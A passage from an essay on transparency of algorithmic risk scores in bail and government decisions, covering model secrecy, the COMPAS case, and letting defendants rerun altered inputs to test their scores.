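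This discipline has limits. Designers can read an ordinary rule in advance and imagine cases in which it would go wrong, but they can't do this with a model whose workings they don't understand. The judge also needs to know what went into a score before she can sensibly depart from it, though she can apply a blood alcohol limit without knowing the reason for it. If she treats the missed dates as a further reason to refuse bail, she may be counting them twice, because the score may already include them.

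The duty also has to apply in the first place. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* argues that design choices in US government software already determine outcomes across many cases without the public notice and comment that the law requires for rules. It says this is urgent because the Social Security Administration is deploying new automated tools and the immigration authorities are expanding theirs.

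Secrecy can prevent both public explanation and reruns. Porębski (2024), in *Institutional black boxes pose an even greater risk than algorithmic ones*, distinguishes programs that nobody can interpret from programs whose owners keep them secret, and thinks secrecy is especially threatening when courts use the programs. Secrecy can make even the simplest model opaque. If the bail program used a short formula, the man could check his score by hand, but only if he were allowed to see the formula. Eric Loomis never saw how COMPAS had produced his scores, and a simpler formula would not have helped him if it had also been kept secret.

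A rerun needs less access than that, because the man's lawyer only has to submit an altered file and read the new score. A company could allow this without publishing its formula. It would have to keep the version that produced the original score, since next year's model might score the same file differently. It might also limit how many altered files each defendant may submit, in case a rival could use enough of them to reconstruct a simple formula, but even a limit of 20 would let the man check whether a different postcode changes his score.
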